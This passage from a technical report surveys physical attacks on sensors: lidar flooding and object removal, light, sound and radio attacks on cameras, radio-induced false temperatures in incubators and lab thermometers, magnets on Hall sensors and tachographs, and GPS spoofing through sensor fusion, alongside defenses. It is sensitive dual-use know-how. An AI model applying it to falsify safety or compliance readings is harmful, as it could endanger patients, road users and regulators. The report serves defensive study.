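where τ and ε are small tolerances. The ratio survives the trip because both pulses hit the same object and weaken by the same factor. Pulses sent with strengths 5 and 3 might return a million times weaker, but still in the ratio 5 to 3.

In a test with a pedestrian 40 meters away, the method preserved 73 percent of the measurements during flooding, while none survived without it. This evidence is promising but preliminary because the prototype did not yet vary the pulses in real time. Instead, the team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recorded data afterward. They note that defending against an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require another method, since a relay preserves both the gap and the ratio.

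Software can also recover the real echoes after an attack. A lidar's receiver records how the incoming light varies over time but usually keeps only the strongest peak. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) kept the whole recording. Many lidars receive light from several directions at once, and a broad attacking beam produces the same pulses in every direction's recording, whereas real echoes differ with the objects in each direction. A neural network learned to recognize the false pulses and remove them.

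The network recovered 92 percent of hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73 percent in driving tests, while simply subtracting what the recordings had in common did not work well. Those tests used a production-ready lidar that the team had modified to output the full recordings. An ordinary lidar discards them, so the method cannot recover vehicles from a signed log that contains only the finished point cloud.

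### Attacks on moving cars

Before 2025, researchers had attacked lidars only from within about 15 meters, and only on vehicles approaching at 5 kilometers per hour or less. Keeping a laser on a small target on the roof of a fast car is much harder. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built roadside equipment that located the lidar by its infrared light and tracked it automatically. They tested it on a private road against a human-driven car traveling at up to 60 kilometers per hour, starting the attack from up to 110 meters away.

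The attack was meant to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. When it targeted the Livox Horizon, the detector missed the pedestrian at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 meters away, which is about its braking distance at 60 kilometers per hour. Speed made little difference to the results. Without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 meters, so the attack caused the failures at those distances.

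The result for the Hesai AT128, a pulse-coded lidar, is harder to interpret. At 60 kilometers per hour, the reported success rate was 100 percent beyond 40 meters, 87 percent between 30 and 40 meters, and 50 percent between 20 and 30 meters. But even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49 percent of the time between 20 and 30 meters, so the attack may have added little or nothing there. The attack had a clear effect at longer range, where the detector normally worked better. The researchers attribute the drop at close range mainly to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light and so did not trigger the attack.

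Researchers made a false wall appear in front of a moving car that carried a VLP-32c lidar. At 60 kilometers per hour, the wall contained about 1,000 points on average when the car was 20 to 30 meters away. A false object needs to appear only briefly to cause hard braking, but an attacker who wants to hide an object has to keep it hidden until the car can no longer stop in time.

### From a missed object to a crash

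An object detector is only one part of a driving system. Other software tracks objects from one scan to the next, combines the lidar with cameras and radar, and decides how to steer and brake. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how an error would have to pass through these stages. For a hidden object to cause a collision, the system must rely mainly on lidar, and the detector must keep missing the object at close range. If either condition fails, a successful attack on the sensor may have no effect on the car.

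Sato and colleagues tested this directly in their comparison of lidars by running the full Apollo system in a driving simulator, where a car approached another car at 40 kilometers per hour. They applied the effect of flooding, as measured on each lidar, from a set distance onward and counted the collisions in 10 runs.

| Lidar | Main defense | Attack starts at 10 m | At 15 m | At 18 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
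| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Two pulses at once | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| RoboSense Helios | Timing randomization | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse coding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attacks that began late mostly failed. A detector's error rate can be a misleading guide to whether the car will crash. Flooding the XT32 lidar made the detector miss the car up to 32 percent of the time, yet the simulated car never crashed. The researchers think the tracking software bridged the gaps, because the detector still found the car in most scans. Conversely, timing randomization lowered the attack's success against most detectors, but the car with the Helios, which randomizes its timing, crashed as often as the one with the VLP-16 when the attack began at 18 meters or more.

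The XT32's perfect score in 10 simulated runs predates a stronger attack that lets the laser cool between bursts. In a later outdoor test on the same lidar model, that attack hid a stationary car from Apollo's detector 98 percent of the time for 15 seconds. Nobody has repeated the simulated runs with it, so they are weak evidence that pulse coding still prevents crashes.

In their road study, Sato and colleagues also attacked a real self-driving vehicle running the open-source system Autoware. The vehicle normally stopped 7 meters before an inflatable car, but during the attack it drove into it. In a separate test, the vehicle stopped for a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

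These are the first published attacks on a vehicle under the control of such a system, but the conditions were easier than on a public road. The vehicle traveled at no more than 5 kilometers per hour in the collision test and 15 in the wall test, and its VLP-32c lidar had neither timing randomization nor pulse coding. A person drove in the 60-kilometer-per-hour tests, which used newer lidars for the removal attacks.

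The team found no major technical obstacle to attacking cars on public roads and, before publishing, warned companies that use lidar. But they did not test a commercial robotaxi, and they acknowledged that companies such as Waymo may have defenses. A robotaxi's cameras and radar might also detect an object that the lidar misses, but this would help only if the software gave their data enough weight. In Cao and colleagues' 2023 study of removal attacks, detection rates dropped by 43 to 76 percent in three models that combined a camera with lidar.

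### Four ways to alter a camera's image

A lidar can compare an echo with the pulse it sent, but a camera can't use pulse coding because it normally emits no light and records whatever light comes in.

The simplest attack on a camera is to blind it. Petit and colleagues aimed a small laser at a Mobileye driver-assistance camera, and the glare hid part of the scene. A driving system can detect that it has lost part of its view and slow down, so an attack that leaves the image looking usable is more dangerous. Researchers have found four ways to do this.

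**Projected light and lens flare.** When a bright light shines into a camera, some of it bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens and lands elsewhere on the image sensor, forming a spot that photographers call a ghost. If the light comes from a projector, the ghost contains the projected pattern and can appear away from the projector in the picture. The camera's automatic exposure also darkens the rest of the scene in response to the bright light, which helps the attacker. In *GhostImage* (2020), Man, Li and Gerdes used a cheap projector and patterns designed to fool image-recognition software. They tested three cameras, indoors and outdoors, and succeeded up to 100 percent of the time at favorable distances.

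**Flickering light and the rolling shutter.** Most digital cameras expose an image row by row, an arrangement called a rolling shutter. A light that flickers too fast for people to notice may be on while the camera exposes one row and off during another, which produces stripes. If the camera takes a time R to go through all its rows and the light flickers f times a second, the image contains about

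f × R

pairs of bright and dark stripes. A light that flickers 500 times a second produces 10 pairs if R is 0.02 seconds. Each row adds up the light it receives during its exposure, so the stripes fade if that exposure lasts for many flickers.

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, lit objects with LEDs that flickered in a calculated pattern. The objects looked normal to people, but stripes in the camera image made recognition software give a wrong label the researchers had chosen, up to 84 percent of the time. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, shone modulated light into the camera and hid up to 75 percent of the objects that detectors would otherwise have found.

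**Sound and image stabilizers.** Many cameras contain a motion sensor that detects shaking and a mechanism that shifts the lens or image sensor to compensate. Sound at the motion sensor's resonant frequency can make it report movement while the camera is still, and the compensation then causes the blur it is supposed to prevent. For a small false rotation at a rate ω, the blur has a length of about

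FωE,

where F is the focal length measured in pixels and E is the exposure time. With F = 1,000 pixels, a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees per second) and an exposure of 0.02 seconds, the image smears by 10 pixels.

Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, chose sounds that would blur camera images in ways that mislead object detectors. They made detectors, including Apollo's, miss objects, report nonexistent ones or mistake one kind for another. Signing the motion sensor's readings along with the picture would not necessarily expose this, because the readings would show movement and the picture would be blurred, much as if someone's hand had shaken too hard for the stabilizer to correct.

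An image sensor turns light into electric charge and then converts the charge into voltages. Radio waves can add a voltage in the wiring during this conversion. In a charge-coupled device (CCD), an older type of image sensor still found in professional and scientific cameras, the charges pass through an output amplifier one after another, so the timing of the interference determines which pixel it changes. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2022), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, used this to control the brightness of individual pixels and disrupt automatic barcode scanning. The attacker doesn't need a clear view of the lens. Phones and cars mostly use CMOS sensors, which read out their pixels differently, so the same degree of control may not be possible there.

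These experiments measured mistakes by recognition or scanning software. They did not use the attacked camera to control a car, so they do not show whether tracking and other sensors would have corrected the errors.

### Deceptive scenes in front of a working camera

An attacker can also leave the camera alone and change what is in front of it. *MobilBye* (2019) used a projector on a drone to display false traffic signs to a passing car, and a Mobileye driver-assistance system read them as real signs. The camera was working correctly, because it recorded light that was really there. The same is true of a printed sign, a sticker on a stop sign or a life-size picture of a pedestrian.

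A projector aimed into the lens, as in *GhostImage*, creates a mark that exists only in the camera's image, whereas a picture projected onto a wall is also visible to anyone standing nearby. Projecting onto a wall is therefore staging, like holding a hairdryer to a thermocouple.

Deceptive objects often work less well on commercial cars than in research. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars on the market. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but most did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it once. An attacker hiding a stop sign from such a system has to prevent every detection as the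 car approaches. Memory does not give the same protection against a false sign, because the system may store it after a single detection.

Some cameras sign their pictures so that news organizations and courts can check where an image came from. If someone points such a camera at a high-quality screen showing a fabricated event, the camera produces a new photograph with a valid signature, the correct time and possibly the correct location. The signature would also be valid if someone used flickering light or radio waves to alter the image before the camera signed it.

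The two deceptions require different checks. Better shielding or a different shutter can protect the image sensor from interference, but neither would reveal that the camera was pointed at a screen. Depth measurements can help detect a screen because it is flat, unlike a real street. Sony's system for authenticating photographs records depth information for this purpose. Depth measurements can't expose a staged event with real people and props, because everything in the scene has the right shape.

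## Interference with meters, thermometers and speed sensors

Many compliance records come from sensors much simpler than cameras and lidars. A thermometer shows whether a clinic kept its vaccines cold, a meter shows how much electricity a customer used, and a speed sensor shows how long a truck driver went without a break. Researchers have falsified such readings with radio waves and magnets. Truck drivers were already using magnets to fake rest periods by 2009. Officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an used cotton yarn to lower pollution readings.

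### Wires that act as antennas

A radio wave pushes electric charge back and forth in any conductor it passes. The wire between a transducer and its amplifier therefore acts as an antenna, most efficiently when its length L is about a quarter of the wavelength:

L ≈ c/(4f),

where c is the speed of light and f is the frequency. A 7.5-centimeter wire responds most strongly at about 1 gigahertz, close to the frequencies that mobile phones use.

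The resulting voltage is usually only a few millivolts. That is too little to affect a digital circuit, where a 0 and a 1 are about a volt apart, but a microphone's signal is only about a millivolt before amplification. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) used this weakness to inject sound into webcams and a Bluetooth headset from up to 1 to 2 meters away, with a transmitter of less than a tenth of a watt. The longer distances in the paper, 11 meters and more, are calculations.

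The injected sound was clear enough for the song-recognition service Shazam to identify a song sent by radio, and for a bank's automated telephone line to accept a credit card number injected as keypad tones. On a speech intelligibility scale from 0 to 1, the radio signal scored 0.72 and speech played through a loudspeaker scored 0.69. The radio signal entered the circuit behind the microphone's diaphragm, so the diaphragm's mechanical limits did not affect it.

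The quarter-wavelength rule is only a rough guide to which frequency will work. It came within about 6 percent for the headset but was wrong by a factor of about six for a sensor board with longer wires, because the components at each end of a wire also affect its response. An attacker therefore usually has to find the right frequency by experiment.

Foo Kune and colleagues also tested three implantable defibrillators and a pacemaker, which sense the heart's voltage through long wires. In open air, false heartbeats made all four stop pacing, at median distances of 0.7 to 1.6 meters. None of the devices responded when completely submerged in salt water, which conducts electricity much as the body does. When only the tips of the wires were in the water, the two devices tested that way responded at 3 to 5 centimeters. The team concluded that there was no urgent risk to public health.

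Ordinary shielding also works well. The team coated a webcam with a conductive material, leaving large holes for the lens, the buttons and the microphone. Even with these holes, an attacker would have needed 10,000 times as much power for the same effect. Since received power falls with the square of the distance, the original transmitter would have to be at roughly one hundredth of the distance.

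### From a radio wave to a false temperature

To falsify a thermometer, an attacker has to turn the radio wave into a steady voltage. The transistors at the input of an amplifier can do this because their response is not perfectly linear. If a wave of amplitude V reaches a transistor that carries a steady current I, the average current rises by

ΔI = (I/4)(V/V_T)²,

where V_T is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Engineers call this effect rectification. A 5-millivolt wave raises the current by about 1 percent, and doubling the wave's amplitude quadruples the error. Depending on the frequency and the circuit, the reported temperature may go up or down. A filter after the amplifier can't remove the error, because a genuine temperature signal is also nearly constant.

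A small false voltage can cause a large error in a sensor's reading. A common type of thermocouple, a thermometer made of two different metals joined at one end, produces only about 41 microvolts per degree Celsius, so a false voltage of 1 millivolt at its amplifier's input looks like a change of about 24°C.

In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues tested medical, laboratory and consumer equipment with a transmitter of up to 4 watts, about as powerful as a walkie-talkie. The table gives results for six of the devices.

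| Device | Largest false rise at 10 cm | Largest false fall at 10 cm | Farthest distance for an error of 0.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant incubator | 58.4°C | 15.9°C | 5.8 m |
| Fisherbrand laboratory thermometer | 37°C | 22°C | 3.4 m |
| Thomas laboratory thermometer | 16°C | 50°C | 1.6 m |
| Laboratory oven | 42.4°C | 2.8°C | 3.3 m |
| Laboratory refrigerator and incubator | 0.9°C | 3.3°C | 0.6 m |
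| Thermal test chamber | 3.4°C | 2.9°C | 0.3 m |

For several devices, the room was too small to measure the maximum range of the interference, so the team estimated it by assuming that the error falls with the square of the distance. That assumption fails at close range. An unshielded thermocouple read 56°C too low at 3 meters and 909°C too low at 10 centimeters. The error was about 16 times as large at the shorter distance, but under the assumption it would have been 900 times as large. The assumption may hold better farther from the antenna, but the estimated ranges are less reliable than the measured ones.

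The incubator experiment shows how a false reading can change a real temperature. An incubator heats or cools until the infant's measured skin temperature matches the setting. If T is the true temperature, e is the error and S is the setting, the controller brings T + e to S, so

T = S − e.

When radio waves falsified its skin temperature readings, the incubator adjusted its heating, much as the yacht's crew corrected their course when they steered by a false GPS position. In an attack from 1.9 meters away, the incubator heated its cabin to 38.5°C in less than 10 minutes. In another test, from 1 meter, it let the cabin cool from 36°C to 29°C. The radio waves also affected the reading through a wall 15 centimeters thick.

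No alarm sounded in either test. One alarm compares the measured skin temperature with the setting, but the controller keeps the two close as long as it can compensate for the error quickly enough. A separate sensor triggers an alarm if the air gets hotter than 38.5°C, and there is no alarm for a cold cabin.

Clinics and laboratories use thermometers with certified calibration to record the storage temperatures of vaccines and biological samples. From half a meter away, the transmitter could make one of these thermometers show 49°C or 20°C when the true temperature was 26°C. A clinic relying on such false readings might throw away good vaccines or use spoiled ones.

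A second thermometer of the same kind offers little protection if it is close to the first. The thermal test chamber had two thermocouples in different places, one behind a metal panel, but the radio signal shifted both in much the same way, so their readings would still have agreed.

Some circuits are less vulnerable than others. A platinum resistance thermometer connected to one amplifier board showed no stable error from radio waves, although a signal fed directly into its terminals did change the reading. Metal housings also help, but radio waves can enter through the openings needed for screens, buttons and air. Tu and colleagues therefore proposed building a small radio receiver into critical equipment to detect signals at the frequencies that affect its amplifier. A prototype detected one such signal from 3 meters away. The receiver would warn the user that a reading might be wrong,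 and software might then estimate and correct the error.

### Hall-effect sensors and magnets

A Hall-effect sensor measures a magnetic field. Inside it, a current flows through a small piece of semiconductor. A magnetic field pushes the moving charges toward one side, which creates a voltage V proportional to the field B:

V = kB,

where k depends on the sensor.

Any electric current creates a magnetic field around its wire, so a Hall sensor can measure a current without touching the wire. At a distance r from a long, straight wire carrying a current I, the field is

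B = μ₀I/(2πr),

where μ₀ is a physical constant. A current of 10 amperes produces a field of 0.2 millitesla 1 centimeter away. If a magnet adds a field Bₐ in the same direction, the sensor's voltage becomes

V = k(B + Bₐ).

A magnet that adds another 0.2 millitesla makes the sensor report 20 amperes. If someone turns the magnet around, the two fields cancel and the sensor reports zero.

In *Hall Spoofing*, Barua and Al Faruque (2020) used an electromagnet to interfere with a solar inverter, which converts direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. The inverter measures current with Hall sensors and adjusts its output accordingly. Placing the electromagnet 5 centimeters from the sensor in a commercial 140-watt inverter changed the output voltage by as much as 32 percent and raised the power delivered to a small test grid to 3.4 times its normal level.

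The experiment shows that a false current reading can alter the inverter's real output, but it is weaker evidence about power grids. Barua and Al Faruque discussed a 100-kilowatt inverter without testing one, and they only simulated the effect on a 2.3-megawatt grid. An attacker would also have to hide a magnet very near the sensor.

Manufacturers can reduce the effect with layered magnetic shielding or a pair of Hall elements arranged so that a field acting equally on both cancels out. A stronger magnet can overcome either measure, as Barua and Al Faruque noted in *The Hall Sensor Security* (2021). A very strong field also saturates the sensor, and no software can then recover the true value. *PreMSat* presents a defense against saturation in which the device generates an equal and opposite magnetic field to cancel the attacker's.

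Electricity customers who want a lower bill may hold a strong magnet against their meter. The magnet can saturate the iron core of the transformer that many meters use to measure current, which makes the meter record too little. Enlit, an energy trade outlet, describes meters that contain Hall sensors only to detect such magnets. A sensor that measures the field in three directions can detect a magnet however the customer holds it. The same precaution would suit the power meters in a data center, whose operator may also want a lower reading.

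### The digital tachograph

Truck drivers in the EU must take a break of at least 45 minutes after four and a half hours of driving, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024). A tachograph records whether they do. In a digital tachograph, a sensor on the gearbox produces a pulse each time a gear tooth passes, because the tooth changes the magnetic field at the sensor. A recording unit in the cab counts the pulses. If the sensor sends n pulses a second and the truck produces w pulses per kilometer, the speed in kilometers per hour is

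v = 3600n/w.

With 8,000 pulses per kilometer, 200 pulses a second mean that the truck is traveling at 90 kilometers per hour.

Cryptography protects the data from the sensor onward. The sensor and the recording unit share secret keys and exchange encrypted messages, so a driver can't simply connect a fake sensor to the cable. When an inspector or the trucking company downloads the records, they come with a digital signature that exposes later editing.

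Drivers got around this protection by attaching a strong magnet to the sensor. The magnet's field overwhelms the small changes that the gear teeth cause, so the pulses stop. With n = 0, the calculated speed is zero, and the driver can select "rest" while driving. The sensor is genuine, the link is intact and the signature on the record is valid. In October 2009, Commercial Motor reported that magistrates in Rochdale, England, had fined a driver £200 for this. The maximum penalty for tachograph fraud was a £5,000 fine and two years in prison.

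The European Commission responded with *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009), which placed the unprotected step between "the source of vehicle movement and the motion sensor". From October 2012, the regulation required a new type of sensor that either is immune to magnetic fields or reacts to them so that the recording unit records a fault. It also required the recording unit to compare the sensor's data with at least one independent source of data on the truck's motion.

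If the gearbox sensor indicates zero speed while the other source shows movement for more than one continuous minute, the unit must record a "vehicle motion conflict". This rule suits the magnet fraud because a magnet makes the sensor read zero. It is weaker against a device that makes the truck seem slower but still moving, because the regulation made comparing speeds above zero optional. The unit stores the conflict in its own memory but not on the driver's card, so an inspector who reads only the card will miss it.

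Newer "smart" tachographs, required in newly registered vehicles since June 2019, use a satellite navigation receiver as the second source. A driver who uses a magnet would therefore also have to block the satellite signals or fake them to match a parked truck. This is possible but takes more equipment and care than attaching a magnet.

The changes reached vehicles slowly because the 2009 regulation did not require companies to replace tachographs that still worked. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) allows first-generation digital units, in service since May 2006, to stay in use for domestic transport until they wear out. Since July 1, 2026, the rules have also covered vans of more than 2.5 tonnes on international trips, according to the European Labour Authority's *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles*.

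Tachograph manipulation has continued, but enforcement figures do not show how common it is. According to a European Parliament summary, it rose in 2021 and 2022 relative to other offenses found at the roadside. All recording-equipment offenses together made up 11 percent of the total, up from 10 percent in the previous two years. These figures do not separate magnets from other methods.

The rise could reflect more fraud or better detection, but it did not come from more checks. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), the number of vehicles stopped for roadside checks fell from 4.1 million to 3.6 million. The number of officers trained to analyze digital tachographs fell by 15 percent, and the amount of equipment they had for this work fell by 36 percent.

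Better targeting is a plausible explanation. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) describes a system that detects signs of manipulation remotely, so officers can choose which trucks to stop. The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* reports that inspectors used such remote readers during a week of coordinated checks, which uncovered manipulated tachographs. Officers who stop mostly suspicious trucks will find more fraud per check even if drivers cheat no more than before.

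### The air monitors in Xi'an

In early 2016, officials from a district environmental bureau in Xi'an repeatedly entered an automatic air-quality station and stuffed cotton yarn into its sampling inlets. One of them had kept a key when the station moved to a new site. The yarn filtered out some of the pollution, so the instruments' readings made the air look cleaner than it was. The station sent its readings to China's national monitoring center.

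In this documented case, people manipulated the air around the instruments without interfering with their circuits, and the instruments correctly measured the air that reached them. Reviewers at the national center noticed unusually low readings, and an inspection then uncovered the fraud.

In 2017 a court in Xi'an sent the officials to prison for damaging a computer information system. China's Supreme People's Court later published the case as guidance for other courts. Blocking the inlet legally counted as interfering with the computer system because the system was meant to sample the air and report on it.

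### Who had access to the sensor

The attacker in the radio attacks on microphones and thermometers is assumed to be an outsider, so success depends on distance, power and shielding. The inverter attack requires someone to leave a magnet near the sensor, as a visitor or a maintenance worker might. The truck drivers and the Xi'an officials, who were being monitored themselves or worked for the bureau that was, could reach the sensor whenever they liked.

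Much of the research excludes people with physical access to the sensor. Tu and colleagues' work on thermometers did not consider an operator who changes the actual temperature around the sensor. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen found no signal injection outside a laboratory as of 2019, but they excluded attackers with direct physical access, so their finding does not count against the evidence of magnets on gearboxes.

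An insider also has little need for radio equipment. A clinic that wants to hide a broken refrigerator could put the thermometer's probe in a glass of ice water. A second thermometer that staff could not reach might reveal the broken refrigerator.

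## Checking a reading against the physical world

The clinic's second thermometer is useful because the staff can't reach it. Other physical checks also depend on something outside the attacker's control, such as a distant sensor or a random pattern that only the defender knows, so they are harder to build when the attacker owns the sensor.

### Shielding, filters and irregular sampling

The simplest defenses are a shield, which blocks the false signal before it reaches the transducer, and a filter, which removes it afterward. Both work only if the false signal differs in some way from the true one. An opaque cover can protect a microphone from a laser because sound bends around the cover but light does not. A metal cover over a GPS antenna, however, would block the real satellite signals along with the counterfeit ones.

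Interference can also travel along a power or data cable, where a shield around the sensor doesn't stop it. A differential amplifier helps because it measures the difference between two wires. If interference adds the same voltage n to both, then

(v + n) − n = v.

The cancellation is never perfect. An amplifier that reduces the shared voltage by a factor of 10,000 still lets through 0.1 millivolts of a 1-volt disturbance. With a thermocouple that produces 41 microvolts per degree, that is an error of about 2.4°C.

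A dummy circuit can also be used to detect interference. It picks up radio waves just as the real sensor does but doesn't respond to the quantity the sensor measures. A voice should produce a signal in a microphone and none in its dummy, so any signal in the dummy must be interference. The dummy won't detect an attack that affects only the real sensor, such as a laser aimed at the microphone's diaphragm.

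Randomized sampling reduces the effect of interference that has already reached the ADC. It breaks the regular timing that makes an ADC taking 1,000 samples a second report a 5,000 Hz tone as constant acceleration. Suppose the device delays each sample by a random amount of up to 0.2 milliseconds, the length of one wave. The samples then catch the wave at random points, and the average of N samples has a typical error of

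A/√(2N),

where A is the strength of the false signal. A tone that could have shifted the reading by 0.5 g now shifts the average of 100 samples by only about 0.035 g. A truck's real acceleration hardly changes in 0.2 milliseconds, so the irregular timing does little harm. The tone also makes the samples scatter more than usual, which software can use as a warning.

Trippel and colleagues proposed this defense for accelerometers. Like their method of averaging paired samples, it doesn't help against one-sided clipping. It also fails if the attacker can learn the timing, and Xiao and colleagues point out that ADCs emit radio waves that can reveal what a sensor is doing.

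### How many sensors are enough

If several identical thermometers measure the same refrigerator, their median is safer than their average. Suppose five of them show 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 9.0 and 9.0°C, and the last two readings are false. The average is 6.0°C, but the median is 4.1°C, which is a correct reading. If a third thermometer also shows a false 9.0°C, the median becomes 9.0°C. The median stays within the range of the correct readings if fewer than half of the readings are false, but an attacker who controls more than half of the sensors can choose the median.

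Vehicles and factories rarely have five copies of each sensor. They have different sensors whose readings are related by physics, as a truck's speed is related to its changing position. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors such a system can tolerate. They describe the system by its state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed:

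x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t).

The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes what each sensor measures. The readings are y, and e is the amount the attacker adds to each one. The attacker can add any amount to the readings of up to q sensors but can't switch to different sensors later. The defender doesn't know which sensors these are.

The defender can always recover the true state if and only if the state remains observable after any 2q sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining sensors' readings over time are enough to determine it.

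To see why the number is 2q, suppose that removing some group of 2q sensors makes the state impossible to determine. Then two different states, x₁ and x₂, produce identical readings on all the other sensors. Suppose also that one half of the group gives readings that fit x₁ and the other half gives readings that fit x₂. Either the true state is x₁ and the attacker falsified the second half, or it is x₂ and the attacker falsified the first half. Each explanation requires only q false sensors, so it is impossible to tell from the readings which is right.

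Suppose a truck on a straight road has two position sensors and one speed sensor, at most one of which is false. If one position sensor puts the truck at kilometer 10 and the other at kilometer 12, the speed sensor can't show which one is wrong. The condition fails because removing both position sensors leaves only the speed, which doesn't determine where the truck is. Three position sensors would tolerate one false sensor even without a speed sensor, because any one of them gives the position and two successive positions give the speed.

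Fawzi and colleagues prove that for almost all choices of A and C, the limit is the same as for a simple majority, so one of three sensors can be false, or two of five. Exceptions like the truck with two position sensors are mathematically rare but easy to find in practice, because real sensors often measure only one part of the state.

The theorem assumes that the defender knows A and C exactly and that the correct readings contain no noise. Real readings are noisy, and the noise can hide small false values. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings can also take too long, because the number of possible sets doubles with each added sensor, reaching about a million with 20 sensors. The team therefore proposed a faster method that minimizes the total size of the discrepancies, but it is guaranteed to work only under stricter conditions.

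### Sensors that fail together

A single attack can falsify several sensors, and each of them counts toward q. If each of three sensors has an independent 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least two are false is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or about 3 percent. If every attack reaches all three, the chance stays at 10 percent, and the two extra sensors provide no benefit.

Sensors often fail together because they share a weakness or a location. Two accelerometers of the same model resonate at the same frequency, and two GPS receivers on one ship pick up the same counterfeit signals. Xiao and colleagues warn that interference in shared wiring can reach every redundant sensor. Manipulating the surroundings can also mislead sensors of different designs. The cotton yarn in Xi'an would have filtered the air reaching any instrument behind the inlet.

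Engineers can make sensors more independent by choosing types with different resonant frequencies. Xiao and colleagues suggest putting several transducers with different resonances into one accelerometer, so that a tone that disturbs one doesn't affect another. An attacker might overcome this by playing several tones at once, but this design would be cheaper than adding a second sensor to a drone, which requires changes to the circuit board and the flight software. Of the defenses they compared, they rated only redundant sensors as a high burden in all three of cost, usability and maintenance.

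### Sensor fusion

A majority vote gives every sensor equal weight, although some are more accurate than others. The most common method of sensor fusion, the Kalman filter, weights each measurement by its expected accuracy. A self-driving car can use one to predict its position from its motion sensors and then correct the prediction with each new position from GPS or lidar. If the predicted position is x with variance P (the square of its typical error), and a new measurement z has variance R, the corrected position is

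x + K(z − x), where K = P/(P + R).

Many filters also discard outliers. A common test rejects a measurement if

(z − x)²/(P + R) > 3.841.

Suppose the car is in the middle of its lane, so that x = 0. The prediction has a typical error of 10 centimeters (P = 0.01 square meters) and GPS has a typical error of 20 centimeters (R = 0.04), so K is 0.2. The largest false GPS position that passes the test is 44 centimeters to one side, and it moves the estimate by only 9 centimeters.

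Now suppose heavy rain has disrupted the lidar, and the prediction's typical error has grown to 40 centimeters (P = 0.16). K rises to 0.8. A false position 88 centimeters to one side passes the test and moves the estimate by 70 centimeters, eight times as far as before.

The filter also treats the false position as useful information, so it lowers the variance of its estimate to (1 − K)P = 0.032. If the lidar then recovers and correctly puts the car at 0, with a typical error of 10 centimeters, the test gives

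0.70²/(0.032 + 0.01) ≈ 11.7,

so the filter discards the correct reading as an outlier.

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this effect in Apollo's positioning software, which combines GPS, lidar and motion sensors. They first searched for the largest error that false GPS positions could cause in 10 seconds. With simulated, noise-free data, the error never exceeded 7.6 centimeters. Apollo received five lidar positions for every GPS position, so it quickly corrected small errors.

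In data recorded on a real four-minute drive, fusion kept the error that spoofing could cause below 90 centimeters in 76 percent of the 10-second periods. An error of about 90 centimeters is enough to leave the road on a local street. In 14 percent of the periods, the error could exceed 2 meters. It grew exponentially, and the software eventually rejected the lidar's positions as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. They linked it to periods when the software reported high uncertainty in its own estimate and in the lidar's positions.

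The team then designed an attack that waits for such a period. They tested it on six recorded drives, allowing two minutes per attempt. It moved the car far enough to leave the road in at least 97 percent of attempts, and far enough to enter the opposite lane in at least 91.3 percent. These figures use the best settings for each drive, which an attacker wouldn't know in advance. With settings chosen beforehand, the average success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 percent.

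These results come from adding false positions to recorded data, not from transmitting false signals to a moving car. The attack also assumes that the attacker follows the car closely and tracks its position. The results are still strong evidence that the combined position can be wrong even when the lidar is correct. If the car signed only the combined position, an investigator could not see that the lidar had disagreed. Signing the separate readings, including those the filter rejected, would preserve a record of the disagreement.

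The problem also affects sensors other than GPS. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of systems that estimate tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. Spoofing just one of the three changed the combined estimate when it depended mainly on that sensor.

### Feedback and recognition software

Xiao and colleagues also examined closed-loop control and intelligent perception. They concluded that neither these methods nor sensor fusion can fully protect a machine against false readings.

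In closed-loop control, a machine measures the results of its actions and uses them to correct its next action. This gives some protection because heavy parts can't follow a rapidly changing command. According to the survey, flight controllers are immune to most false gyroscope oscillations above about 5 Hz. That can't be true of every aircraft, because sound repeatedly brought down a small drone.

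Feedback also makes readings easier to predict. If a drone receives a command to turn left and its gyroscope registers a right turn, something is probably wrong. Software can build a model of how the machine normally responds to commands and raise an alarm when the readings don't match it.

But feedback can also turn a false reading into real motion, as when a camera stabilizer shakes the camera it is supposed to steady. The danger is greatest when the machine calculates its position from a rate of change, because the errors accumulate. A false acceleration a that lasts for a time t produces a position error of

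½at².

An error of only 0.01 g grows to about 177 meters in one minute.

Intelligent perception software, usually a neural network, recognizes things in sensor data and can often do so despite limited noise. A voice command injected by ultrasound may also fail if the device checks who is speaking. But attackers can use optimization to find signals that make the network produce wrong results, as researchers did when they made Apollo report a false obstacle.

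### Switching off the emitter

Active sensors send out a signal and measure what comes back. Lidars work this way, and so do the drop counters on some hospital infusion pumps, which use infrared light to detect falling drops. Because the defender controls the outgoing signal, they can change it and check whether the incoming signal changes too.

PyCRA, a method published in 2015, switches off the emitter briefly at random times. The receiver gets

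y(t) = g·s(t) + a(t) + n(t),

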